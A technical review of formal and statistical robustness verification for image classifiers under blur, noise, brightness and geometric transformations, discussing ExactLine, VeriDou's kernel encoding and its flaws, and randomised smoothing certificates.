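For time warps, the choice made a difference of only 2 to 6 points. They still have only one parameter, but the perturbation layer has tens of millions of neurons. Each pass through the network probably takes so long that the verifier can check only a few pieces in 60 seconds, whichever way it divides the problem.

### Exact analysis along a line

When a perturbation has one parameter and the network is piecewise linear, a verifier can avoid approximation. The ExactLine algorithm, from Sotoudeh and Thakur's *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), finds every point on a line segment where the network's linear formula changes.

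It processes the network one layer at a time. Suppose the value entering a ReLU is $q$ at one end of a segment and $r$ at the other. If these have opposite signs, the value crosses zero at the fraction

$$\frac{-q}{r - q}$$

of the way along. ExactLine computes this fraction for every neuron in the layer, sorts the results and cuts the segment there. On each piece the layer is now linear, so the piece enters the next layer as another straight segment, and the algorithm repeats the calculation.

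In the example above, the first neuron goes from −1 to 2 and crosses zero at $z = 1/3$. The second goes from −1 to 1 and crosses at $z = 1/2$. Between neighbouring cuts, the predicted class's lead changes at a constant rate, so its lowest value on each piece is at one end. It is enough to run the network at four strengths:

| Strength $z$ | 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead $s(z)$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

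All four values are positive, which proves the property. A failure can't occur between these strengths, as it could between the points of a test grid. Sotoudeh and Thakur show the difference on a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. When they varied the distance to another aircraft, ExactLine found a range where the advice changed from a weak left turn to a strong one, which ordinary sampling had missed.

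A filter query is a single line segment, so ExactLine applies directly. For a warp, ExactLine has to process every straight piece of the path, which is easy for a short uniform shift but not for a speed change whose path has hundreds of thousands of bends.

The number of pieces limits the method. A ReLU layer with $w$ neurons can cut each incoming segment into at most $w + 1$ pieces, so $l$ layers can produce up to $(w+1)^l$. For three layers of 1,000 neurons, that is about a billion. Trained networks produce far fewer, because most of their neurons do not switch along any given segment. On three convolutional CIFAR-10 networks, Sotoudeh and Thakur counted averages of about 2,583, 3,579 and 14,065 pieces along the line from a black image to a test photograph, which is a contrast change from black to full strength. Networks trained to resist adversarial noise had up to five times fewer pieces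 for the same change in input.

ExactLine often finished in seconds on networks with more than 60,000 neurons. The largest network in VeriS's filter experiments has 55,000, so exact analysis might well settle many of the 222 filter queries that NeuralSAT left undecided. The published comparison covers only NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN, not ExactLine.

The algorithm took over an hour on very large ImageNet classifiers, mainly because of their large max-pooling layers, which keep the highest value in each neighbourhood. Storing the hidden values at thousands of cuts often required hundreds of gigabytes, so the program had to process the line in sections. The implementation also uses floating-point arithmetic, which can misplace a cut slightly. Sigmoids have no linear pieces, so a generator that ends in them needs a different method.

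### From one parameter to twenty-five

These advantages shrink as parameters are added. Splitting each parameter's range into ten pieces produces ten queries for one parameter, 1,000 for three, and a million for six.

The number of boxes grows exponentially with the number of parameters being split. If one strength parameter controls all 25 entries of a 5-by-5 kernel, halving its range gives two pieces. If each entry has its own range, halving every range once gives $2^{25}$, or 33,554,432, boxes, and each range is still half its original width. Halving every range again would give about $10^{15}$ boxes.

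A verifier can split the range of whichever parameter most affects the bound and leave the other ranges whole, which works well if only a few parameters matter. This may also explain some successes with more parameters, such as on the bias-field benchmark, which has 16 coefficients. But there is no guarantee that only a few matter among 25 kernel entries that all influence the same pixels.

Neuron splitting becomes more attractive at this point, because the maximum number of cases depends on the number of unstable neurons, not the number of parameters. If the ranges are so narrow that only 20 neurons are unstable, neuron splitting produces at most $2^{20}$, or 1,048,576, cases, and in each the network is linear and easy to check exactly. Halving every kernel range once produces 32 times as many boxes, and those might still not yield a proof. With wide ranges and thousands of unstable neurons,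 neither approach has a useful worst-case limit.

Brückner and Lomuscio tested only the extremes, a single parameter and a separate range for every pixel, so their results do not show at what point between these the better choice changes.

### What is possible in the worst case

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can avoid this growth on all ReLU networks.

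Their starting point is plain enumeration. A ReLU network divides its input space into regions, with a single linear formula in each. Let the network have $d$ inputs, at most $n$ neurons in each hidden layer, and $\ell$ layers including the output layer. The number of regions is then at most of the order of

$$n^{(\ell - 1)d}.$$

An algorithm can list the regions and solve a linear program in each. With one hidden layer of 100 neurons, the formula gives 100 regions for one input, a million for three and $10^{50}$ for 25. For one input, the formula grows in the same way as the limit on the number of ExactLine's pieces.

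Froese and colleagues showed that the exponent has to grow at least in proportion to the number of inputs, even with one hidden layer. Their result assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the hypothesis that 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, takes exponential time in the number of variables. It is still an open question whether some algorithm could halve the exponent or reduce it by another constant factor.

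The proof encodes a graph problem as a network. The graph's points are divided into $k$ groups, and the task is to choose one point from each group so that every two chosen points are linked. The network has $k$ inputs, one for each group, and certain values of each input represent the points in that group. The output reaches a particular maximum only if some choice solves the problem. A verifier that could always bound this output quickly could therefore solve the graph problem quickly, which the hypothesis rules out.

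Verification is NP-hard even with one input if the network may have any number of layers. The proof encodes many choices as the digits of a single number. For the input 352, the first layers would extract the 3, subtract 300, extract the 5, and so on. The remaining layers would check whether those digits solve a logic problem. With a fixed number of layers, the time grows only polynomially with the network's size, but the polynomial's degree rises with depth.

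These networks are artificial, and a classifier trained on photographs is unlikely to encode a logic problem in its response to blur strength. The piece counts from ExactLine are far below the theoretical maximum. Still, the theorems mean that verifiers' good performance on filters must depend partly on the particular networks, and not only on having one parameter. Froese and colleagues could not identify natural conditions that guarantee few regions. Small weights and sparse connections are not enough, since their constructions with one hidden layer have both. They suggest training networks to be easy to verify, or using special architectures.

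### Reusing proofs between pieces

Geometric verifiers often cut the parameter range into many pieces in advance and verify each from scratch. Neighbouring pieces contain similar images, so much of the calculation is nearly the same. Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification*, introduced a way to reuse it:

1. The verifier chooses a hidden layer and finds a region of values there, called a template, for which it can prove that the remaining layers always give the right class.
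2. For each new piece, it computes bounds only as far as that layer.
3. If these bounds fit inside the template, the piece is proved. Otherwise, the verifier continues through the remaining layers as usual.

Reuse does not weaken the proof, because every value the piece can produce at that layer lies inside a region already proved safe. Two pieces can match at a hidden layer even if their images barely overlap. Fischer and colleagues suggest that this happens because the bounds get looser from layer to layer and because networks tend to give similar images similar hidden values.

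Templates made verification on divided geometric ranges 1.6 to 2.9 times faster, but they do not make the underlying bounds more precise. When Fischer and colleagues split a rotation range of 40 degrees in either direction into 200 pieces, they proved 82.1% of the pieces but only 15% of the complete ranges, because one unproved piece leaves the whole range undecided. If the unproved pieces had been scattered at random, almost no range would have been fully proved, so they must cluster in particular images.

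Das and colleagues examined in 2026 when this kind of reuse pays. If a fraction $\rho$ of the pieces match a template at layer $k$ of a network with $L$ equally expensive layers, the share of the work saved is

$$\rho\,\frac{L - k}{L},$$

before subtracting the cost of building and checking templates. In a seven-layer network, a match rate of 80% at layer 3 would save 46% of the work. At layer 6, even a 95% match rate would save only 14%.

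Matches are generally rare in the early layers, where they would save the most work, and more common in the later ones. Das and colleagues measured this on MNIST networks with seven layers of 200 neurons. They combined rotation within 2 degrees, contrast changes within 10% and brightness changes within 1%, cutting each range into 4, 6, 8 or 10 parts, which produced 64, 216, 512 or 1,000 pieces per image. The pattern held at every level of division, and networks trained for provable robustness usually had more matches than ordinary ones.

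Unstable neurons explain much of this pattern. A template has to contain the bounds of every piece it covers, so any neuron that is unstable in one of those pieces is also unstable in the template. If different neurons are unstable in different pieces, all of them are unstable in the template, which soon becomes too loose to prove anything. Having the same stable neurons does not guarantee a match, however, because the bounds may still differ.

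Using templates on every network can therefore waste time. Always placing them at layers 2 and 3 slowed verification by up to 14% on networks where few queries matched. Das and colleagues' tool, FastCert, first tries 200 sample queries per image, then either picks the layers where templates should save time or turns templates off. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed placement, and up to 2.1 times as fast as verification without templates. Those timings come from queries in which a limited number of pixels may take any value, so the gain on geometric ranges could differ.

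A speed-up of this size does little to offset the growth in the number of pieces. A verifier that runs twice as fast can halve the range of one parameter once more in the same time, but halving the ranges of all three parameters in the rotation, contrast and brightness test would create eight times as many pieces.

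## Filters combined with independent noise

A camera that shakes in poor light produces an image that is both blurred and noisy. Separate proofs that a classifier tolerates the blur and that it tolerates the noise don't show that it tolerates both together. Suppose the correct class leads by 0.5, and the worst blur and the worst noise each lower the lead by 0.3. Both proofs succeed, but the two disturbances together could bring the lead down to −0.1.

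*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with VeriDou, a second tool from the four researchers who built VeriS. Earlier filter layers used one strength for the whole kernel, but VeriDou gives every kernel entry its own variable and then adds bounded noise to each pixel. The result is still a single linear layer, but it describes a much larger set of images than the set of blurred, noisy photographs, which makes the many counterexamples hard to interpret.

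### The layer for a three-pixel image

VeriDou defines the kernel as

$$K(Z) = I + \sum_{i,j} z_{ij}\,U_{ij},$$

where $I$ is the identity kernel and $U_{ij}$ has a 1 at row $i$, column $j$ and zeros elsewhere. Each $z_{ij}$ has its own lower and upper bound. Filtering an image with $U_{ij}$ simply shifts it, so the filtered image is the original plus a weighted sum of shifted copies. Each pixel $p$ then receives noise $r_p$ between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$.

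Take an image with one row of three pixels, [0.2, 0.8, 0.4], and a kernel with three entries. With zeros beyond the edges, the layer is

$$x' = \begin{pmatrix}0.2\\0.8\\0.4\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0&0.2&0.8&1&0&0\\0.2&0.8&0.4&0&1&0\\0.8&0.4&0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}z_1\\z_2\\z_3\\r_1\\r_2\\r_3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first three columns hold each pixel's left neighbour, the pixel itself, and its right neighbour. The last three columns add the noise. Setting $z = (1/3, -2/3, 1/3)$ and the noise to zero gives the ordinary three-pixel blur, [0.33, 0.47, 0.4].

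A kernel with $k_1 \times k_2$ entries and an image with $d$ values need $k_1 \times k_2 + d$ inputs. For a 5-by-5 kernel and a CIFAR-10 image, that is 25 + 3,072 = 3,097. The encoding is exact, but the noise adds thousands of input dimensions that a filter with one strength parameter avoids.

### Blur first or noise first

In this layer the noise comes after the filter, so the first pixel is

$$x'_1 = 0.2 + 0.2z_2 + 0.8z_3 + r_1.$$

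If the noise came first, the filter would act on $0.2 + r_1$ and $0.8 + r_2$:

$$x'_1 = 0.2 + 0.2z_2 + 0.8z_3 + r_1 + z_2r_1 + z_3r_2.$$

The last two terms multiply unknowns, which a linear layer cannot do.

Duong and colleagues acknowledge that the order of filter and noise changes the resulting images but state that the network has the same final form either way. Their formula for applying the noise first looks the same only because it places the noise inside the weight matrix. The weights then depend on variables the verifier searches over, so the layer is no longer linear and the products need their own approximations. The experiments apply the filter first, so the error does not affect them.

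Filtering first is also the right order for a shaking camera, because the movement smears the light before the sensor adds its noise. The reverse order would describe software that smooths a noisy picture. For a true blur, a proof for the first order covers the second as well, provided the noise can reach every pixel. Since

$$K * (x + r) = K * x + K * r,$$

the only question is how large $K * r$ can be. If the kernel's weights are non-negative and sum to 1, each value of $K * r$ is an average of noise values and stays within $\varepsilon$. Every image made by adding noise and then blurring is therefore also a blurred image with permissible noise added. Sharpening is different. The absolute values of its weights sum to 3 at full strength, so it can triple the noise, and the proof would need a noise limit three times as large.

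### What the free entries allow

The weights in a predefined kernel all move together, so it can't represent an uneven shake, and kernels for motion blur at 0 and 45 degrees don't cover blur at 30 degrees. Duong and colleagues let the entries vary separately to cover these cases. For a five-pixel motion blur at any angle from 0 to 45 degrees, for example, they mark the 11 positions in a 5-by-5 kernel that the blur line crosses as it turns, and let the variable at each position range from 0 to 1/5.

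Under the paper's definition of the kernel, these bounds exclude the blur. A five-pixel blur has a weight of 1/5 at the centre, where the identity kernel has 1. The centre variable would therefore have to be −4/5, but the bounds do not let it go below 0. The weights in this set sum to 1 plus the sum of the variables, so every kernel except the identity brightens the image. At the upper limits the weights sum to 3.2, which turns a uniform grey of 0.5 into 1.6, well past white. The layer does not clip such values back into range.

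The same problem occurs with the three-pixel image. If each variable ranges from 0 to 1/3, setting them all to 1/3 gives the kernel [1/3, 4/3, 1/3], which turns [0.2, 0.8, 0.4] into [0.53, 1.27, 0.8].

The paper prints the kernel for the 0-to-45-degree example without the identity, with only the variable $z_{33}$ at the centre. As printed, the set contains the true blurs at 0 and 45 degrees, but it leaves out the unperturbed image, because the centre weight can't exceed 1/5. It also includes the kernel whose weights are all zero, which turns every image into the same blank one. A classifier gives the blank image only one label, so it could be robust only for images of that class. Yet the verifier α,β-CROWN proved 36% of the queries with free entries over ranges of angles, on networks with between 10 and 200 classes. Unless the test images came mostly from one class per network, the experiments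 must have used other bounds. The paper gives the size of the kernel variables as 0.1 for one test, but it does not list the bounds for every query. Anyone repeating the experiments could look for them in the VeriDou code, which is linked from Duong's list of publications.

Lowering the centre variable's limit to −4/5 would add both the identity and the true blurs to the set. But the weights could then sum to anything from 0.2 to 3.2, so the set would still include images with a fifth of their original brightness and images with more than three times as much.

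A small change to the layer prevents this. Let the centre weight be whatever remains after the other weights, so that the three-entry kernel is $[a,\; 1-a-b,\; b]$. The layer becomes

$$x' = x + a\,(x_{\text{left}} - x) + b\,(x_{\text{right}} - x) + r,$$

which is still linear and has one variable fewer. With $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1/3, the centre weight is never below 1/3. Every kernel is then a genuine average, and the set includes the identity, the full blur and uneven blurs between them. The same construction works for a longer blur in a single direction. For the range from 0 to 45 degrees, the ten outer weights could add up to 2 and push the centre down to −1. The query would then also need a constraint that the outer weights sum to at most 1, which a plain box of input ranges cannot express.

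### What the containment lemma assumes

Duong and colleagues prove that every kernel that can be written as a mixture of predefined kernels can also be written with free entries. They set each $z_{ij}$ to the difference between the desired kernel and the identity. This works if the variables can take any value, but they never check whether that difference lies within the bounds.

Suppose the free entries are bounded between −0.1 and 0.1. At strength $z$, the centre weight of a five-pixel blur falls by $0.8z$, so the set defined by these bounds contains the blur only up to a strength of 0.125. If the blur can be stronger than that, neither set contains the other. A proof over the free entries would then leave most of the predefined blur unchecked, and a counterexample to robustness against the full blur might lie outside the free-entry set.

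The lemma makes the experiments look like tests on a series of widening sets. If the sets were nested, every proof for free entries would also prove the predefined case, and the extra counterexamples would all come from kernels that the predefined method did not cover. Without suitable bounds, the sets are not nested, so the counts come from partly different verification problems.

### An earlier search over every averaging kernel

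Treating each kernel entry as a free variable predates VeriDou. In *Verifying Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng and Tedrake (2017) searched all 5-by-5 kernels whose weights lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, which leaves 24 free parameters. They also constrained every pixel to lie between 0 and 1. The public tool MIPVerify includes a search over 5-by-5 blurs too. The theorem behind Brückner and Lomuscio's parameterised kernels allows any number of variables, so it already covers a separate variable for each entry. VeriDou's new contributions are the added noise and tests on much larger networks.

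Tjeng and Tedrake used two MNIST classifiers with only 60 and 72 hidden neurons. For each of 500 images and each of the nine wrong digits, a solver searched for the smallest blur that would make the network predict that digit. It either found one or proved that none existed in all 4,500 cases on each network, averaging 1.7 seconds per case on the first and 17 seconds on the second. The slowest case took 46 minutes. A blur could produce the chosen wrong digit in 43% of cases on the first network and 47% on the second.

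The results were very uneven. On the first network, each of the fifty 1s could be misclassified as an 8 under some blur, but only one of the fifty 8s could be misclassified as a 1. A small fraction of images were provably robust to every blur in the set.

This set is also broad, since it includes shifts of up to two pixels. But each pixel of every image in it is a weighted average of neighbouring pixels in the original, and overall brightness stays the same away from the border. Duong and colleagues consider it a limitation of Mziou-Sallami and Adjed's earlier neighbourhood bounds that weights must lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, but this requirement is part of a correct description of blur.

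### The evaluation

Duong and colleagues tested five sets of networks, most of them from verification competitions, with 270,000 to 3.8 million parameters. The images ranged from MNIST digits to small colour photographs with 9,408 values each. The kernels were 5, 7 or 9 pixels wide, and the noise could change each pixel by up to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 10/255. This is more than the already demanding 8/255 used for CIFAR-10. Each query had a 30-second limit.

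Of the 14,340 queries, 8,400 concern motion blur at seven fixed angles, 3,240 concern blur over three ranges of angles, and 2,700 use kernels with randomly drawn weights. Three verifiers ran on every query. The table gives the results for α,β-CROWN on motion blur.

| Blur | Perturbation | Proved | Violated | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed angle | Predefined kernels | 1,113 | 598 | 389 |
| Fixed angle | Free entries | 912 | 865 | 323 |
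| Fixed angle | Free entries, noise on half the pixels | 534 | 1,198 | 368 |
| Fixed angle | Free entries, noise on every pixel | 349 | 1,446 | 305 |
| Range of angles | Predefined kernels | 548 | 163 | 99 |
| Range of angles | Free entries | 289 | 380 | 141 |
| Range of angles | Free entries, noise on half the pixels | 218 | 427 | 165 |
| Range of angles | Free entries, noise on every pixel | 152 | 477 | 181 |

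For fixed angles, the share of queries violated rose from 28% with predefined kernels to 69% with free entries and noise on every pixel. NeuralSAT gave similar results, with 1,422 violations and 398 proofs in the last fixed-angle row.

Timeouts stay roughly level in the fixed-angle rows even though the proofs become much harder. Among queries for which α,β-CROWN found no counterexample, it left 26% undecided with predefined kernels and 47% with free entries and full noise. The supplement to *Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* reports the proportion of queries proved as the networks' robust accuracy, which falls from 56.3% to 16.7% for blur at 0 degrees. Counting every timeout as a success gives upper limits of 75.7% and 31.3%. The fall is large either way, but neither pair of figures measures robustness exactly.

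The choice of verifier can also exaggerate the contrast. Duong and colleagues report that, with Venus, the combined perturbation produced about eight times as many counterexamples as predefined kernels. At 75 degrees, Venus found 23 for predefined kernels and 190 for the combination. But α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each found 73 for the same predefined kernels, so at least 50 of the queries that Venus left undecided had counterexamples. With these stronger verifiers, the combination produced less than three times as many counterexamples as predefined kernels at that angle.

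On the random kernels, Duong and colleagues varied the proportion of entries that were free. As this proportion rose from 20% to 100%, α,β-CROWN's proofs fell from 367 to 228 out of 900, its counterexamples fell from 272 to 173, and its timeouts rose from 261 to 499. If the larger sets of free entries include the smaller ones, every earlier counterexample remains valid, so the verifier must have failed to find many of them in time. These kernels are the furthest from any known disturbance, because their randomly drawn weights need not sum to 1.

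### The perceptual-similarity filter

To compare the perturbations on each network, Duong and colleagues counted only counterexamples that look reasonably like the original image. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares the features that a trained neural network extracts from two images. Identical images score 0, and the cut-off was 0.4. Under this cut-off, noise alone produced violations in 0% to 20% of cases, and predefined kernels in up to 53%. Filters combined with noise produced them in 65% to 99% of cases on four of the five sets of networks and in 24% on the fifth, Oval21.

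The next table shows the first and last of these results alongside a separate test in which the team changed the size of the kernel variables and the noise. All figures are percentages of cases violated.

| Networks | Noise alone, main comparison | Noise 0.01, kernel fixed | Noise 0.01, kernel variables 0.1 | Noise 0.04, kernel variables 0.1 | Combination, main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
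| MNIST-FC | 5 | 5 | 21 | 33 | 75 |
| Oval21 | 5 | 5 | 15 | 20 | 24 |
| Sri-ResNet-A | 20 | 20 | 49 | 61 | 65 |
| CIFAR100 | 0 | 0 | 85 | 88 | 99 |
| TinyImageNet | 20 | 20 | 70 | 75 | 99 |

The first two columns of figures are identical, although the stated noise level for the main comparison is 0.04. Quadrupling the noise would be very unlikely to leave all five results unchanged, so the published figures for noise alone probably use 0.01. If so, the main comparison is between noise of 0.01 alone and a filter combined with noise of 0.04. Separate results for noise of 0.04 with a fixed kernel would show how much of the increase comes from noise alone, but the paper doesn't give them.

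Even so, noise cannot explain most of the increase. With the noise held at 0.01, freeing the kernel entries raised violations on CIFAR100 from 0% to 85%. Quadrupling the noise then added only 3 percentage points.

The filter has some weaknesses as a safeguard. It acts after the verifier has returned a counterexample, and a verifier normally returns only one per query. If that image scores above 0.4, a closer counterexample may still exist in the set. This could lower the count especially for predefined kernels, because their full-strength blurs change the image so much. A low score also doesn't show that a camera could have produced the image. For example, a brighter image with the same shapes may pass the filter, even though no blur would brighten it.

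### Fragile networks or too wide a set

Duong and colleagues conclude that networks that appear robust to specific perturbations become much more vulnerable when perturbations are combined. Some of the evidence points to fragile networks. Many of the published counterexamples look almost the same as the originals, and they typically score around 0.8 out of 1 on SSIM, another similarity measure. A classifier whose output changes on such an image has a weakness, whatever caused the change.

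The Oval21 results are also evidence that the perturbation set alone doesn't explain the violations. Those networks were trained for robustness, and combining filters with noise produced violations in only 24% of cases, though the other 76% includes an unknown number of timeouts. If the set consisted mainly of unrecognisable images, robust training should have helped much less. Tjeng and Tedrake's experiment gives separate support, since most of their images failed even though every kernel was a true average, but their networks were tiny and weren't trained against blur.

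But letting the kernel entries vary freely also allows changes that are neither blur nor noise. Even if only the five entries along a horizontal line can each vary by 0.1 in either direction, the kernel's weights can sum to anything from 0.5 to 1.5. A uniform grey of 0.5 can then become anything from 0.25 to 0.75, a change of up to six times the permitted noise. If all 25 entries of a 5-by-5 kernel can vary this much, the sum can range from −1.5 to 3.5, and a negative sum inverts the image.

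The results by angle are compatible with this explanation. With predefined kernels, α,β-CROWN found 73 to 105 violations per angle. With free entries, the range narrowed to 117 to 132. Duong and colleagues take the stable results across angles as a sign that robustness does not depend on specific geometric properties. But the counts would also be stable if many counterexamples worked by changing the total weight, which is possible at every angle.

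Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, use the term false positive for a counterexample that a domain expert would not consider a violation. VeriDou's counterexamples raise a slightly different problem, because an expert might agree that the network should have classified the image correctly but deny that the failure had anything to do with camera shake. Some permitted kernel and noise produce each image exactly, so it is a valid counterexample within the set that VeriDou searches, but it is spurious as an example of the blurred and noisy photographs that motivated the search. Brückner and Lomuscio had already warned that counterexamples from a very general set of kernels may be hard to interpret.

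The evidence therefore supports both explanations, but doesn't show how many counterexamples each one explains. The verifier returns a kernel and a noise pattern with every counterexample, so checking whether the kernel's weights are non-negative and sum to 1 could help to separate them. Duong and colleagues do not report these kernels. Failing the check would not be conclusive, because a genuine blur with different noise might produce the same image. Repeating the queries with the centre weight set to 1 minus the sum of the other weights would settle the question. For a single blur direction, this would only require changing the linear layer's weights.

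## Statistical certificates from randomly transformed inputs

The proofs so far bound a trained network's outputs, which gets harder as the network grows. Randomised smoothing avoids this by building a new classifier around the network. This classifier applies many random transformations to an input, runs the network on each result and returns the class predicted most often. If that class leads by a wide enough margin, it provably stays the most common prediction over a range of transformations, up to a small chance of error that the user chooses.

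*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) uses a classifier's majority vote over copies of an image with Gaussian noise added to every pixel. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021), short for transformation-specific smoothing, instead randomises the parameters of a transformation.

### The radius for a brightness change

Suppose the transformation adds a number $b$ to every pixel, and the voting classifier draws $b$ from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. Let $p$ be the probability that the network assigns class A after such a draw, which is the share of votes A would receive if the number of draws were unlimited.

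Suppose the image has already been brightened by $\alpha$. Adding a random $b$ to it is the same as adding $\alpha + b$ to the original, so the vote runs over a Gaussian centred on $\alpha$ instead of 0. The proof has to bound how much this shift could reduce A's share.

All it knows about the network is that the brightness changes leading to class A have total probability $p$. An upward shift moves probability from low values to high ones, so A loses most if the network chooses it for every change below some threshold $t$ and for none above it. Let $\Phi(v)$ be the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $v$. Then $\Phi(t/\sigma) = p$, so $t = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$, and A's share after the shift is

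$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{t - \alpha}{\sigma}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\alpha}{\sigma}\right).$$

This stays above one half as long as $\alpha$ is less than

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

The same argument works for darkening. With $\sigma = 0.4$ and $p = 0.9$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.28 and the radius is 0.51, or about half the full brightness range in either direction.

In practice $p$ has to be estimated from a finite number of votes. Li and colleagues take 100,000 votes and replace $p$ with a lower confidence bound that has a 0.1% chance of being too high. If 90% of the votes go to A, the radius drops only from 0.513 to 0.506. With 1,000 votes and the same share, it would be about 0.44.

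The number of votes also caps the radius. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 cannot certify more than about $3.8\sigma$. This explains why, in *TSS*, certified accuracy on ImageNet for shifts of up to 100 pixels was 0.0% with $\sigma = 20$ pixels but 50.0% with $\sigma = 30$. A 100-pixel shift is $5\sigma$ at $\sigma = 20$, which is above the cap. At $\sigma = 30$ it is about $3.3\sigma$, which can be certified if A gets at least about 99.96% of the votes.

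### Transformations that combine into one

The derivation relied on one property of brightness changes: applying two in a row is the same as applying one with a different parameter. Li and colleagues call such transformations resolvable. In symbols, for every $\alpha$ there is a function $\gamma_\alpha$ such that

$$T(\beta,\, T(\alpha, x)) = T(\gamma_\alpha(\beta),\, x).$$

For brightness, $\gamma_\alpha(\beta) = \alpha + \beta$. Gaussian blurs also add up if the parameter is the variance of the blur. This parameter sets the true width of the blur, whereas the filter encodings mix a sharp image with a blurred one. Since a variance can't be negative, Li and colleagues draw it from an exponential distribution. With mean $m$, the radius is $-m\ln(2(1-p))$. On ImageNet they used $m = 10$ and certified variances up to 36, or a standard deviation of six pixels. Certifying a variance of 36 requires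 98.6% of the votes.

The property must hold for the images the software produces, and clipping breaks it. Brightening a pixel of 0.8 by 0.4, clipping it to 1 and darkening it by 0.4 gives 0.6 instead of the original 0.8. The brightness certificates therefore apply to unclipped images. Li and colleagues also treat shifts with reflection padding as resolvable, but ordinary mirroring at the edge does not satisfy the property. Moving [1, 2, 3, 4] one place to the right gives [1, 1, 2, 3], and moving it back gives [1, 2, 3, 3] instead of the original. Wrapping the pixels around to the other side would satisfy the property, so whether the shift results are valid depends on how the software fills the edge.

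### Rotation and scaling

Rotating an image by 15 degrees twice differs slightly from rotating it by 30, because interpolation loses some detail each time. For rotation and scaling, TSS therefore returns to Gaussian noise on the pixels:

1. It rotates the image to $N$ evenly spaced angles across the range.
2. It computes an upper limit $M$ on the distance between any rotated image in the range and the nearest of these $N$ images. The distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel differences.
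3. At each of the $N$ angles, it takes a vote over noisy copies and computes the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$.
4. If the same class wins every vote and every radius exceeds $M$, the certificate holds for the whole range.

The second step is deterministic and doesn't use the network. The program measures distances at a finer set of angles and uses a limit on the slope to cover the angles in between, much as DeepG does for single pixels. On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues used 556 angles for the votes and 200 finer samples in each interval between them. With only one level, they would have needed votes at about 110,000 angles. They also divide the 0.1% error among the $N$ votes, so the chance of a false certificate for the image stays at 0.1%.

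The next table gives certified accuracy, the percentage of 500 test images that the voting classifier classified correctly and certified over the whole range. The last column gives the classifier's accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, where an ordinary network of the same design scored 74.4%.

| Transformation | CIFAR-10 range | Certified | ImageNet range | Certified | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
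| Gaussian blur | Variance up to 16 | 63.6% | Variance up to 36 | 51.6% | 59.2% |
| Shift | Up to 20 pixels | 80.8% | Up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 73.0% |
| Brightness | ±40% | 87.0% | ±40% | 70.0% | 72.2% |
| Contrast and brightness | ±40% each | 82.4% | ±40% each | 61.4% | 72.2% |
| Rotation | ±30° | 63.6% | ±30° | 30.4% | 46.2% |
| Scaling | ±30% | 58.8% | ±30% | 26.4% | 50.8% |

On MNIST, certified accuracy was above 90% in every test. These results date from 2021, and later work has revisited the resolvable transformations.

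Pixel noise reduces accuracy on large photographs. For rotation, raising the noise's standard deviation from 0.25 to 0.5 increased certified accuracy from 9.8% to 30.4% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 55.6% to 46.2%. Raising it to 1.0 lowered both. Under the strongest scaling attacks, the undefended ImageNet network classified 49.8% of images correctly, while the voting classifier managed only 36.4%. Smoothing may have made the classifier less robust to scaling, although the undefended network has no certificate and a better attack might find more failures.

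### General Lipschitz and combined transformations

TSS needs a separate derivation for each combination of transformations. Korzh, Pautov and colleagues (2024), in *General Lipschitz*, replace these derivations with a numerical calculation. They limit how quickly a class's vote share $h$ can change as the transformation parameter $\beta$ moves away from no change. The limit has the form $r(h)\,g(\beta)$. Dividing by $r(h)$ and integrating along a path to $\beta$ gives the condition

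$$\hat g(\beta) < \xi(\tfrac12) - \xi(1 - h), \quad \text{where } \xi(h) = \int \frac{dh}{r(h)}$$

and $\hat g(\beta)$ is the integral of $g$ along the path. The other classes together hold a share of $1 - h$ and would have to reach one half to change the result. The right-hand side measures how far they have to climb, and the left-hand side limits how far they can. For Gaussian brightness changes, $\xi(h) = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(h)$ and $\hat g(\beta) = |\beta|$, which gives the same radius as before.

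For other combinations, the program estimates the limit by simulation. It draws random transformation parameters and calculates how quickly each becomes more likely as $\beta$ changes. A network's vote share would change fastest if it voted for the class on exactly the draws where this rate is highest, so sorting the draws by rate and averaging the top fraction $h$ gives the steepest possible slope. The program does this once for each network and type of transformation. After that, each image needs only a vote, and checking the end of a path certifies every point along it.

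Korzh and colleagues compared their method with TSS and *GSmooth* (Hao, Ying and colleagues, 2022), which trains a substitute network to imitate complicated transformations. The table gives certified accuracy on 500 ImageNet images with 1,000 votes each. A dash means the comparison has no result for that method.

| Transformation | Range | General Lipschitz | TSS | GSmooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
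| Brightness | ±0.4 | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Shift | ±56 pixels on both axes | 49% | 28% | 45% |
| Contrast and brightness | 0.6 to 1.4, ±0.4 | 62% | 59% | 62% |
| Brightness and shift | ±0.2, ±56 pixels | 46% | 2% | – |
| Gamma and contrast | 0.8 to 1.4, 0.6 to 2.0 | 62% | – | – |
| Contrast and shift | 0.8 to 1.2, ±25 pixels | 9% | – | – |
| Shift, blur, brightness and contrast | ±3 pixels, 1 to 3, ±0.1, 0.95 to 1.05 | 20% | – | – |

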